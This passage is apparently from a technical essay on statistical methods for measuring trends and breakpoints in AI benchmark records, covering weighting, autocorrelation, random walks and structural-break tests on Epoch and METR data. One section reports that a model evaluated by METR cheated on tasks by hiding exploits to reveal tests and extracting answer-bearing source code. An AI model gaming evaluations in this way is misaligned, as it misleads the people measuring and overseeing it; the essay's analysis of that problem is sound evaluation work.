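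A weight of one-thirteenth is extreme because it allows only for measurement error. Even perfectly measured models would scatter around the trend, since releases are irregular and some models are better than others. Each model's weight should therefore be 1/(σᵢ² + v), where v is the variance of that scatter. If we assume the scatter has a standard deviation of 2 points, GPT-3.5 gets about one-fifth of o3's weight.

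The interval widths are also estimates. GPT-4's interval narrowed from 18.1 points in the extended table to 9.3 in the September 2026 edition. Its weight relative to o3 rose from one-thirteenth to about one-ninth, although o3's interval also narrowed.

The table below shows the results of applying several methods to Epoch's 17 records, with the bend fixed at 8 April 2024. Standard errors are in brackets. GPT-5 has no interval, so the calculation uses GPT-5 Pro's. The last two rows allow for measurement error but not for scatter.

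| Method | Points per year before | Points per year after |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, usual formula | 8.3 (1.0) | 15.5 (1.6) |
| OLS, White's formula | 8.3 (1.1) | 15.5 (0.9) |
| OLS, White's formula adjusted for leverage | 8.3 (1.4) | 15.5 (1.2) |
| OLS, errors from Epoch's intervals | 8.3 (2.0) | 15.5 (1.5) |
| WLS, weights from Epoch's intervals | 8.1 (1.7) | 14.3 (1.2) |

Weighting hardly changes the slopes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that their trend in time horizons wasn't sensitive to the choice between WLS and OLS. The method of calculating the standard error makes a bigger difference. For the early slope, the standard error is about twice as large when calculated from the intervals as with the usual formula. WLS reduces it only from 2.0 to 1.7, because the early slope still depends almost entirely on the early records and weighting can't make up for the missing measurements.

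### Standard errors that allow for unequal variance

The second row uses a formula that the econometrician Halbert White published in 1980. It keeps the OLS line and changes only the standard error. For a single straight line, the variance of the slope is

Σ(t − t̄)²·r² / [Σ(t − t̄)²]²

The analyst doesn't need to know each model's error variance, because the method uses the model's squared residual as an estimate of it. A single squared residual is a very poor estimate, but in a large sample the errors in these estimates average out.

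With only 17 points, White's standard errors don't fully account for the unequal measurement error. GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG both lie about 1.1 points below Epoch's fitted line, although their intervals imply standard errors of 8 and 10 points. Because White's formula relies on the residuals, which are small here, it treats two of the least precise measurements as if they were precise. Influential points cause a similar problem, because they pull the line towards themselves, which makes their residuals too small. A common adjustment divides each residual by 1 minus the model's leverage. This raises the standard error of the early slope from 1.1 to 1.4, still well below the 2.0 that the intervals imply.

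The wild bootstrap also uses each model's own residual. It adds that residual, with a random sign, to the model's fitted value, refits the line, and repeats this thousands of times. Unlike the ordinary bootstrap, it never moves a residual to another date or drops a model, so a noisy period stays noisy. To test for a break, the analyst builds the artificial series from a single straight line, searches each one for its best breakpoint, and counts how often the improvement in fit is as large as in the real data.

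But the wild bootstrap has the same weakness as White's formula. GLaM moves by only about a point in either direction in every artificial series. With simple random signs and a fixed breakpoint, the two methods give the same standard errors. The six early records also allow only 64 combinations of signs. With so few records, a model's published interval is a better guide to the size of its error than its residual is.

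### Errors that models share

WLS, White's formula and the basic wild bootstrap all assume that errors are independent across models. Benchmark scores violate this assumption because models take the same tests. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the sets of tasks that different models complete.

Shared errors can make comparisons more precise. Suppose two models' horizons each have a standard error of 0.5 doublings. The standard error of the difference between them is 0.71 doublings if the errors are independent, but only 0.39 if the errors have a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure). METR says that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals would imply, though it sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

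The horizons of the newest models depend largely on the same few long tasks, so an error in the length of those tasks shifts all the recent points together and can look like a bend in the trend. The early ECI records may also share errors. In the extreme case, where errors are perfectly correlated across the four models from 2021 and 2022, the standard error of the early OLS slope rises from 2.0 to 3.7 points a year.

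Published intervals don't show how errors are correlated across models. METR runs a separate bootstrap for each model, so an analyst who takes weights from its intervals can't tell shared error from independent error.

On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no confidence intervals because Epoch fixes their scores at 130 and 150. Their benchmark results are as noisy as those of other models, but this noise affects the other models' scores instead. If noise makes the measured gap between the two models 10% too large, fixing it at 20 points shrinks all other gaps by about 9%. Slopes in points per year also shrink by about 9%, but the ratio between two slopes stays almost the same.

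The stated errors therefore understate the uncertainty in the frontier's rise between the two anchor dates, and some of the missing uncertainty appears instead in the periods before and after. A naive weighted fit would also give GPT-5 infinite weight, because its stated error is zero, and force the trend line through its score of 150.

### When the scoring rule matters more than the noise

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's summer 2026 model, was subject to a measurement error that no confidence interval covered. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

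| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first rule is METR's standard one, but it probably understates what the model could do, since the model may have been able to solve some of the failed tasks without cheating. The third rule credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, though it seems like a reasonable compromise.

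The scoring rule alone creates a gap of at least 4.6 doublings between the lowest and highest results, which is more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The standard interval of 5 to 40 hours covers only 3 doublings. METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend. This is sensible for judging risk, but a result interpreted using the trend can't also be evidence about the trend. On the ECI, which provides a separate check, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, slightly below Claude Fable 5.

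Leaving such models out of the series makes growth look slower, because the models most likely to exceed METR's measuring range are the strongest ones. Mythos Preview presents the same problem, because METR reported its horizon as at least 16 hours. A censored regression can use a lower bound like this. For most models, it calculates the probability of the measured value under a given trend, and for Mythos Preview, it calculates the probability of any value above 16 hours.

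### Carrying the uncertainty through to the trend

The best remedy is to start from individual task results instead of treating each model's score as a finished measurement. Kwa and colleagues note that estimating task difficulty, time horizons and the trend in separate stages loses information. An analyst with the task results could proceed as follows:

1. Resample the task families, then the tasks within them, using the same draw for every model, and then resample each model's attempts.
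2. Re-estimate every model's score from the resampled results.
3. Work out again which models set records.
4. Fit the trend, including any search for a breakpoint, and save the slopes and their ratio.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the spread of the results.

Using the same draw for every model preserves the errors they share, and reselecting the record-setting models with each draw allows for the chance that a model held the record by luck.

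Epoch already does part of this for the ECI by refitting its trend to resampled versions of the index and then adding the scatter of models around each line. For 3 September 2026, this gives a trend value of 165.3 and a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for a new record. GPT-6 Astra's 166 is near the middle of that interval. The upper end is 5.5 points above the trend, which is less than five months of progress at 14 points a year, so a model four months ahead of the old trend would still be inside the interval.

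METR's intervals leave out the noise in human task times. Randomly varying these times in the bootstrap wouldn't solve the problem, because the recorded times already contain noise and adding more would exaggerate it. When METR added about as much noise as the data already had, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 rose by between 0% and 150%. A Bayesian model that estimates the true times together with the AI models' abilities would be better, and METR hopes to explore this.

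The resampling method must also suit the type of curve being fitted. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* notes that the standard bootstrap is unreliable for isotonic regression, and therefore draws only n^(2/3) of the n observations in each resample, which would be about 37 of METR's 228 tasks.

Resampling cannot determine how cheating should be scored. The clearest solution is to run the whole procedure once under each scoring rule and publish the trends side by side, so readers can see whether an apparent break depends on the rule.

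## Dependence over time and non-stationary series

OLS assumes that after a score above the trend line, later scores fall back towards it. If they don't, the estimated rate of progress changes little, but its uncertainty can be several times larger, and the evidence for a break in 2024 looks much weaker.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

A trend-stationary series scatters around a fixed line:

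y_t = a + b·t + e_t

A random walk with drift has no fixed line. Each value starts from the previous one:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ is the drift, the average gain per period, and e_t and n_t are random shocks. Adding up the steps of the random walk gives y_t = y_0 + μ·t + (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_t). The first two terms form a straight line, as before, but the error is now the sum of all shocks so far.

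Suppose the frontier rises by 10 points a year and a new model scores 5 points more than expected. If the series is trend-stationary, the forecast for next year stays the same, because the trend line hasn't moved. If it is a random walk, the forecast for every later date rises by 5 points.

Suppose each deviation from the trend line equals ρ times the previous deviation plus a new shock. If ρ is 0, the errors are independent. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the effect of each shock fades gradually. If ρ is 1, the effect never fades, and the series has a unit root. Subtracting the trend does not make such a series stationary, because the variance of the deviations keeps growing, but the changes from one period to the next are stationary.

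There are good reasons to expect benchmark records to resemble a random walk, since developers build on one another's advances and a running maximum can't fall. But some shocks fade. A company that releases a model three months early brings progress forward without adding to it. GPT-4, with its year-long lead, may be an example. Measurement errors also fade once better models replace the mismeasured one. The frontier therefore probably combines lasting advances in technique with temporary effects of timing and measurement.

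Evidence from other technologies favours the random walk. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied the logarithm of cost for 53 improving technologies, including transistors and beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each up to 20 years ahead, estimating the drift using the previous six years of data. The random walk was more accurate on average than a regression on time, especially over short periods. But costs can get worse, unlike a running maximum, so the result may not apply to record scores.

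### Trends and bends that aren't there

A random walk can move a long way in one direction by chance, and in a regression this can easily look like a trend. Granger and Newbold drew attention to the problem in 1974 by simulating regressions between unrelated series, and economists call such results spurious regressions. In *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series* (1988), Stock and Watson generated 1,000 random walks of 150 observations with no drift and regressed each on time. The trend was significant at the 10% level in a standard test for 91% of them, and the median R² was 0.42.

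Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that regressing a trendless random walk on time gives an R² of around 0.44, regardless of the length of the series.

AI benchmark records are clearly rising, so the more relevant case is a random walk with drift. OLS then estimates the drift almost as well as any method can, but it badly understates the uncertainty. With n evenly spaced points, the slope's true standard error is roughly √(1.5·n) times the one OLS reports, or more than four times as large with 14 points. The ratio grows with n because OLS assumes the points' deviations from the line are independent, although most of each deviation comes from earlier shocks.

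A random walk also produces false bends. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) shows that the residuals from a line fitted to a random walk have strong artificial cycles, and that the dominant cycle is 83% as long as the series. The residuals therefore tend to form one long wave. If they are high at both ends and low in the middle, the series looks as though it sped up partway through.

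A straight line fitted to the 14 ECI records from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro in Epoch's extended table lies below the first two, above the next five, and below six of the last seven. A break in 2024 would produce this pattern, but a random walk with constant drift could too.

A false bend can easily pass a significance test. Suppose 14 evenly spaced records follow a random walk with constant drift, and an analyst fits a line with a bend at the midpoint. On average, the bend reduces the sum of squared residuals by about three-eighths compared with a straight line. The estimated change in slope is typically about 2.6 times its reported standard error, above the 2.2 needed for significance at the 5% level. Searching for the best-fitting bend date makes false bends even more common.

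### The drift from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro

In a random walk, the average gain per period is the sum of all the gains divided by the number of periods. The intermediate scores cancel, which leaves

drift = (last score − first score) / elapsed time

In Epoch AI's extended table, GPT-3.5 scores 118.62 in March 2022 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 in November 2025. The gain of 35.37 points in 1,344 days (3.68 years) gives a drift of 9.6 points a year. OLS gives 10.4 points a year for the same 14 records.

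If every shock is permanent, the analyst can estimate the drift from the total gain between the first and last of the 14 scores without losing any information about it. The 12 scores in between only show how large the shocks are, which the analyst needs for the standard error.

To calculate the standard error, suppose the shocks over a gap of Δt years have variance σ²·Δt, so a gap twice as long has twice the variance. Each of the 13 gains then gives an estimate of σ²:

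(gain − drift·Δt)² / Δt

Adding the 13 estimates and dividing by 12 gives a σ of 9.1 points for a gap of one year. The standard error of the drift is σ/√T, where T is the 3.68 years from the first observation to the last. This gives a standard error of 4.7 points a year, compared with 1.1 from OLS.

The figure of 4.7 is doubtful because two very short gaps account for 80% of the estimated variance. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.0 points more than GPT-4o, which came out 11 days earlier, and o3 scored 2.7 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated one week earlier. The calculation treats these gains as evidence of very high volatility, but they more likely reflect measurement error and release timing, and the date for Gemini 1.5 Pro is probably wrong. Excluding these two gaps from the estimate of σ reduces the standard error to 2.3.

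One can instead assume that each new record adds a random amount from the same distribution, regardless of the time since the last record. Farmer and Lafond use the corresponding formula for yearly data, in which the standard error of the drift is K/√m, where K is the standard deviation of the gains and m is their number. With K at 2.1 points and m at 13, the standard error is 0.59 points per record, or about 2.1 points a year at 3.5 records a year.

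Under the random walk, the uncertainty is therefore two to four times as large as the OLS estimate. It may be larger still if part of each shock carries over into the next period. Farmer and Lafond used this carry-over to explain why their squared forecast errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. The same dependence in AI records would increase the standard errors of the drift by nearly 40%.

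The result also depends heavily on the first and last scores. If the series starts with Gopher, 97 days before GPT-3.5, the drift is 12.7 points a year instead of 9.6. GPT-3.5's wide interval implies a standard error of about 5.4 points, which alone adds an uncertainty of 1.5 points a year to the drift.

The random walk leads to different forecasts too, because it starts from the latest score and not from a fitted line. From Gemini 3 Pro, a drift of 9.6 points a year gives 161.6 for GPT-6 Astra's release date, 4.4 points below its actual score. The standard error of a forecast τ years ahead is

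σ·√(τ + τ²/T)

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from uncertainty about the drift. For Astra, the standard error is 8.9 points with the larger estimate of σ and 4.4 with the smaller one. Astra's score is therefore compatible with a random walk whose drift never changed, although the hinge predicted the score much better.

### Correcting the OLS standard error

An analyst can keep the OLS line and adjust only its standard error for autocorrelation, which is correlation between a series and its earlier values. For the 14 records, the correlation between one residual and the next is about 0.56. If a share ρ of each error carries over into the next, the true standard error in a long, evenly spaced series is about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times the usual one. At 0.56 that factor is 1.9, which raises the standard error from 1.1 to just over 2. As ρ approaches 1, the factor grows without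 limit, so the correction fails when autocorrelation is strongest.

The estimate of ρ also tends to be too low in short series, because the fitted line absorbs part of the slow movement. A random walk has a ρ of 1, but when a line is fitted to 14 of its points, the estimate from the residuals averages only about 0.4. An observed 0.56 is therefore consistent with a random walk. Nelson and Kang found that the Cochrane–Orcutt method, which estimates ρ and then subtracts that share of the previous value from each observation, only partly prevents false trends.

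Newey and West's method, published in 1987, doesn't assume any particular form of dependence. It extends White's formula by adding products of nearby residuals. Write uᵢ = (tᵢ − t̄)·rᵢ, where rᵢ is the residual of record i. The variance of the slope is then

[Σuᵢ² + 2·Σ_ℓ w_ℓ·(Σuᵢ·uᵢ₋ℓ)] / [Σ(t − t̄)²]²

The lag ℓ runs from 1 to a maximum L that the analyst chooses, and the weight w_ℓ = 1 − ℓ/(L + 1) shrinks for more distant pairs. With L = 0, the formula reduces to White's. Positive products between neighbours increase the estimated variance.

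| Method, 14 records | Points per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, usual formula | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| OLS, White | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| OLS, Newey–West, 1 to 5 lags | 10.4 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Random walk, same variance per record | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| Random walk, variance grows with time, two shortest gaps left out | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| Random walk, variance grows with time | 9.6 | 4.7 |

Newey–West adds very little here, and using more lags doesn't help. OLS makes the uᵢ sum to zero, so the estimated variance would be exactly zero if every pair of records had full weight. The method works when the dependence dies out well within the length of the series, which never happens in a random walk.

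### When a break looks like a random walk

A random walk and a trend with a break can each be mistaken for the other. Standard unit-root tests, such as the Dickey–Fuller test, take ρ = 1 as the null hypothesis and reject it if deviations from the trend line fade quickly enough. If the trend has a break that the test leaves out, the series stays away from the fitted line for years, so the shocks seem permanent.

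This matters in economics because many series seemed to have a unit root. As Stock and Watson describe, Nelson and Plosser tested 14 annual American series in 1982, mostly output, prices and wages, and could reject a unit root only for the unemployment rate. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, proved that standard tests can't reject a unit root when a series actually follows a stable trend with one break, even with unlimited data. When he allowed for a drop in level at the 1929 crash, he could reject a unit root for 11 of the 14 series. He concluded that most shocks fade, and that the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil price shock were the exceptions.

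The ECI shows the same effect. A single line through the 14 records leaves a residual correlation of 0.56. With a bend on 8 April 2024, the correlation falls to 0.04, and the squared residuals fall from 216 to 33. A possible Perron-style interpretation is that progress follows a stable line, shocks fade, and only the 2024 change is permanent.

The near-zero correlation between neighbouring residuals is weaker evidence for a break than it seems. Fitting a line with a bend at the midpoint to 14 points of a random walk leaves an expected correlation of only about 0.1. The large fall in the squared residuals is better evidence, because adding the bend reduces their sum by 85% for the ECI but by only about 38% for an average random walk.

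In *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, Zivot and Andrews objected that Perron treated his break dates, 1929 and 1973, as given, although everybody already knew that something unusual had happened in those years. They instead estimated the date by running the test at each candidate date and keeping the result that counted most strongly against a unit root. Taking the most extreme of many results makes it too easy to reject a unit root, so they derived stricter thresholds. Anyone who treats April 2024 as a known break date in the ECI is open to the same objection, since Epoch found that date by searching the scores.

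When the data choose the break date, the test's thresholds assume that a series with a unit root has no break. If a series has both, the break alone can make the test reject the unit root. *On infimum Dickey–Fuller unit root tests* (Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor, 2014) shows that, for a change of slope, the test statistic grows without limit as the sample gets larger if the break falls in the first two-thirds of the series. A break in April 2024 would meet that condition, since it is 56% of the way from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3 Pro. Rejecting a unit root with this test therefore wouldn't establish that the frontier returns to a stable line, because the frontier could equally be a random walk whose drift rose in 2024.

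### Tests that allow for both

To find out whether the pace changed, one doesn't have to settle whether shocks last. Some tests for a break are valid either way.

*Simple, Robust, and Powerful Tests of the Breaking Trend Hypothesis* (Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor, 2009) combines two tests. The first is best when the errors are stationary, and it checks for a bend in the level of the series. The second is best when the errors have a unit root, and it checks for a change in the average gain from one period to the next. The combined test is an average of the two, with weights calculated from the data. Nearly all the weight goes to the first test if the errors look stationary, and to the second if they look like a random walk.

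For the 14 ECI records, the two components disagree badly. Assuming independent errors, the bend raises the slope from 4.5 to 16.0 points a year, and the difference is 7.8 times its standard error. In the random walk, the average gain is 4.2 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and 16.6 from then on. The standard error of the difference is

σ·√(1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

where T₁ and T₂ are the lengths of the two periods, 2.07 and 1.61 years. With σ estimated from all the gaps, the difference is only 1.3 standard errors, which is no evidence of a break. If the two shortest gaps are left out of the estimate of σ, it is 2.9, which is fairly strong evidence. All three figures overstate the evidence, because they treat the date as known in advance.

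The strength of the evidence for a break therefore depends on how permanent the shocks are and how much of the short-term scatter is measurement error. The combined test can't solve this problem with 14 records, because its weights depend on a very poor estimate of persistence.

Perron and Yabu's test, also from 2009, uses a single regression. It estimates ρ, sets the estimate to exactly 1 if it is close enough, and subtracts ρ times the previous value from each observation before testing for a break. This is an ordinary regression on the scores when ρ = 0 and a regression on the gains when ρ = 1. Again, a poor estimate of ρ can lead to the wrong test.

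For a trend with no break, *A simple, robust and powerful test of the trend hypothesis* gives a test and a confidence interval for the slope that remain valid whether the errors are stationary or have a unit root. With enough data, an analyst who only wants to report the average pace could use this interval instead of the OLS interval.

### A slope that drifts

The rate of progress might also change a little all the time instead of all at once. A state-space model can represent this by separating what the analyst measures from an underlying state that changes over time:

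- measured score = true level + measurement error
- next level = level + slope + level shock
- next slope = slope + slope shock

The variances of the three kinds of shock determine how the series behaves. If the level and slope shocks both have zero variance, the true level is a straight line and the series is trend-stationary. If only the slope shocks have zero variance, the level is a random walk with constant drift. If the slope shocks have positive variance, the slope is a random walk, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a break date. Stock and Watson mention that some economists prefer such a model for the output of certain countries.

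The Kalman filter is an algorithm that estimates the level and slope. It predicts each new score from the current estimates, compares the prediction with the result, and adjusts the estimates. The adjustment is larger if the score is precise or the estimates are uncertain. The filter suits benchmark data well because the analyst can enter each model's measurement error from its published interval and let the shocks grow with the time between releases. A surprising gain in seven days would then count mostly as measurement error, as it should when calculating the drift.

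Allowing the slope to drift makes long forecasts much less certain. Suppose the slope, measured in points per year, typically changes by 3 over a year (an invented figure). That drift alone gives a forecast a standard error of about 1.7 points at one year ahead and 4.9 points at two. The variance from slope shocks grows with the cube of the forecast period, while the variance from level shocks grows only in proportion to it.

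It is hard to estimate how much the slope drifts. In short series, the most likely value is often exactly zero even when the slope does drift, and the model then reduces to a constant rate. The analyst can instead assume a value, but that choice largely determines whether the faster gains of 2024 count as a change of pace or as a run of lucky shocks. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts became more accurate as they used longer histories, up to 16 years. This suggests that the technologies they studied improved at fairly stable rates, because old data would have made the forecasts worse if the slopes had drifted a lot.

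### What 15 to 20 irregular points can't show

Farmer and Lafond consider most of their series, which often have 15 or 20 yearly values, much too short for unit-root tests. A frontier series of 14 to 18 records has the same problem. If ρ is 0.8, a shock shrinks by half after about three records, so a series of 14 covers only four or five half-lives. The test will usually fail to reject a unit root even when there is none, so that result is not evidence of one.

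The irregular spacing makes dependence harder to handle, because standard tests measure time in observations, not days. In the ECI series, the gap between observations ranges from 7 to 364 days. If the correlation between errors halves every 100 days, it is 0.95 across the shortest gap and 0.08 across the longest, so no single ρ or Newey–West lag describes both. Carrying the best score forward to every day gives even spacing, but the resulting series rarely changes, and each change is a permanent jump. A unit root test would probably indicate a unit root in such a series whatever the real process was.

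The usual tests also assume that shocks can be positive or negative, but every step in a record series is a gain. Fitting a state-space model to the scores of all leading AI models, including those that didn't set a record, would avoid part of this problem.

Published unit-root tests on AI benchmark records seem to be rare. Epoch AI reports no test for autocorrelation or a unit root with its hinge fit. Its bootstrap draws models independently, so it doesn't reproduce shocks that last from one model to the next.

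*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) applied an augmented Dickey–Fuller test to the scores of individual systems during training, which, unlike benchmark records, can form long, regular series. The test rejected a unit root in 72% of training runs, and in 92% after the scores were replaced with their changes. The paper treats the runs as approximately random walks because taking changes removed most of the dependence over time, but a 72% rejection rate more naturally suggests that many were not.

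Farmer and Lafond had only short series, so they pooled them. They assumed that all technologies follow the same kind of process with different drifts and volatilities, put the forecast errors on a common scale, and tested them together. Researchers could do the same with dozens of AI benchmarks, but they would gain less than from the same number of independent series. The same few models set records on many of the benchmarks, and a single advance such as reasoning training would appear in all of those series at once.

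## How strong the evidence for a breakpoint is, and how soon one can be found

The case for a break looks strongest if the errors are independent, but even then the bend that Epoch AI found in April 2024 only narrowly passes a standard test when all 17 records are included, because Epoch searched thousands of dates to find it. Epoch didn't run the tests described here. The results for its records come from calculations on its published table.

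### A date fixed in advance

The econometrician Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. It compares the residual sum of squares of a single line (RSS₁) with that of a fit that includes a break (RSS₂):

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q] / [RSS₂ / (n − p)]

Here n is the number of records, p is the number of coefficients in the fit with the break, and q is how many of those the break adds. The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per added coefficient, and the bottom is the remaining error variance. If nothing changed at the break, F should be around 1.

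The analyst has to choose the breakpoint date without looking at the scores. The best candidate is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Fitting separate lines before and after that date, instead of a single line, lowers the residual sum of squares from 237 to 133. After accounting for the two extra coefficients, the F statistic is 5.1, and the chance of a value at least that high without a break is about 2%. A hinge at the same date, where the slope changes but the line doesn't jump, also gives about 2%.

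The large-sample version of the test is too lenient here. It compares the result with a chi-squared distribution, as the Stata command *estat sbknown* does. For the two separate lines, this would give a probability of 0.6% instead of 2%, because the chi-squared distribution doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the error variance from only 17 records.

### A date found by searching

For a hinge on 8 April 2024, the F-statistic is about 10. The probability of getting a value at least that high by chance would be 0.7% if the date had been chosen in advance. But Epoch selected it as the best of 5,000 candidate dates, so the actual probability is higher.

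The 5,000 tests aren't independent, since moving the bend by a few hours hardly changes the line. For the dates of these 17 records, searching for the bend raises the chance of a false positive at the 5% level to as much as 23%, about the same as running five independent tests.

Donald Andrews published the best-known correction, the sup-F test, in 1993. It compares the largest F over all candidate dates with a higher threshold. Researchers find the thresholds by simulation, and Anatolyev explains that they depend on the significance level, the number of coefficients that may change, and how much of each end of the series the search leaves out. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) corrected the original table, whose values for eight coefficients were too small.

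For one coefficient and a search that leaves out 10% of the data at each end, the threshold is about 9.2 at the 5% level and 12.7 at the 1% level. Epoch's bend exceeds the 5% threshold but not the 1% threshold. However, these thresholds are for large samples and regressors without a trend. Perron and Yamamoto place the test among methods for stationary regressors, but the regressor here is the calendar date, which always increases.

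Robert Davies's method, which he published in 1977 and extended in 1987, suits this problem better. Imagine plotting the test statistic against the candidate date. For a false positive, the curve must either start above the threshold or cross it on the way up. The probability is therefore at most the chance of starting above the threshold plus the expected number of upward crossings. A version for regressions with an unknown error variance gives

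p ≤ p₁ + (L/π)·(RSS₂/RSS₁)^((n − 4)/2)

where p₁ is the probability for a date fixed in advance. L measures how much the shape of the hinge changes over the search. To calculate it, remove the straight-line part from each hinge, find the angle between neighbouring hinges (the angle whose cosine is their correlation), and add up the angles. For these records L is 3.7, so the bound is 0.007 + 0.035, or about 4%.

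This method gives a 5% threshold of F = 9.4. Andrews's threshold of 9.2 is close only because two errors in it nearly cancel. His test allows for abrupt changes, which give a search more chances to find an apparent break than a hinge does. This raises his threshold, while assuming a large sample lowers it.

Epoch's resampling test, in which the hinge usually beat the single line on AIC, doesn't measure the risk of a false positive. Each sample is drawn from records that already contain the apparent bend, whether or not it arose by chance. By the formula above, AIC would favour a hinge in up to a third of series with no bend, and BIC in up to 17%.

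### Three early scores decide the result

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on where the series starts. The table holds the breakpoint fixed at 8 April 2024 and drops the oldest records.

| First record | Records | RSS, one line | RSS, hinge | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 | 17 | 237 | 138 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 14 | 216 | 33 | 61 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 13 | 134 | 29 | 36 |

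Without Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, the F statistic is six times as large, and having searched for the break date no longer changes the conclusion. These three models have the lowest scores in the series. They make the early slope look steep, so the later acceleration looks smaller. They also scatter widely around the line, which raises the error variance in the denominator of F.

The bend that Epoch AI found is an acceleration in every row, but the evidence for it can be borderline or overwhelming, depending on three poor measurements. Even the larger values of F are unreliable, because they are based on only two or three records before the bend and assume independent errors.

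### More breaks and fewer records

There may have been more than one break. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method that adds breaks one at a time. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest residual sum of squares, subject to a minimum segment length. It then tests whether another break would improve the fit by more than chance allows, and stops if it would not. *Critical values for multiple structural change tests* (Bai and Perron, 2003) provides formulas for the test's thresholds over a wide range of settings.

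Adding a second break greatly improves the fit to Epoch's records. With one line up to GPT-3.5, another from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and a third from Gemini 1.5 Pro onwards, the residual sum of squares falls to 27. The slopes are 45, 2 and 14 points a year. Taken literally, they mean that progress was extremely fast in the winter of 2021–22, almost stopped for two years, and then resumed. But the first slope is based on only four poorly measured scores.

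AIC is too lenient with a fit like this, which has many parameters for the number of observations. The usual small-sample correction, AICc, adds a further penalty:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1)

The parameters k include the coefficients and the break dates. Strictly, they should also include the error variance, which Epoch's count leaves out.

| Fit | k | AIC | AICc | AICc with error variance counted |
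|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Hinge | 4 | 43.6 | 46.9 | 51.1 |
| Three separate lines | 8 | 23.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 |

The fit with three separate lines has by far the best ordinary AIC. In the last column, it is slightly worse than the hinge, and all three fits are within 1.6 of one another.

Epoch converts its AIC difference of 5.2 into an evidence ratio with the formula e^(difference/2), which gives 13.5 in favour of the hinge over the single line. The ratio falls to about 4 with AICc, and to about 2.2 if the error variance is also counted as a parameter. If one line and one hinge were the only possibilities and equally plausible beforehand, a ratio of 13.5 would make the hinge 93% likely and a ratio of 2.2 would make it 69% likely. Epoch also reports a Bayes factor of 5.7, derived from BIC.

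None of these ratios takes account of the records since November 2025, which have stayed close to the steeper line.

### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues studied how soon an analyst could detect a new break, which tests on past data don't show. They used artificial data in which they knew the break's true date. In their example, they spread 600 models over ten years, with abilities that rise steadily at first and then faster from the start of 2027. They generated 30 benchmarks whose difficulty keeps rising at the old rate, and gave each model a random quarter of them. They kept only scores within certain limits, such as 5% to 95%, and estimated the abilities from these scores as they would with real data.

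They then fitted a line with one bend, mainly to the frontier models, and let the data choose the date. If the slope ratio exceeded a threshold, they counted the acceleration as detected. They varied three things:

- the size of the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times the old rate)
- the noise (from half to four times a baseline level)
- the share of models that accelerated (25% or 100%)

With baseline noise and all models accelerating, a doubling in the rate of progress was detected within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most. Raising it eightfold, from the lowest level to the highest, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made unexpectedly little difference.

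The method often raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data with no acceleration, their method detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. Someone who thought a doubling 10% likely beforehand would raise that to about 23%. Epoch AI's public summary says the method can "reliably detect" a doubling in two to three months and doesn't mention the false alarms. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

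An acceleration may be harder to detect in real data than in the simulations. The simulated noise is normally distributed, but three of the four tests that Ho and colleagues ran on the residuals from their real data rejected a normal distribution. The formula in their appendix also adds noise only before the acceleration. If their code did the same, detection was easier than it should have been. The simulated break is also sudden, whereas Epoch acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual.

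On the real data, the slope ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2, so the method didn't formally detect the 2024 acceleration. When the sparse data on models from before 2023 was included, the ratio was about 1.7. A threshold of 2 is also an odd choice for detecting a doubling, because if the true ratio is exactly 2, about half of all unbiased estimates will fall below it, however much data there is.

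### How long a new break takes to show

A short calculation gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose the old slope is known and the analyst fits a new line to the m records since the break. They come h years apart and have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ. For evenly spaced dates, Σ(t − t̄)² is about h²m³/12, so the standard error of the new slope is

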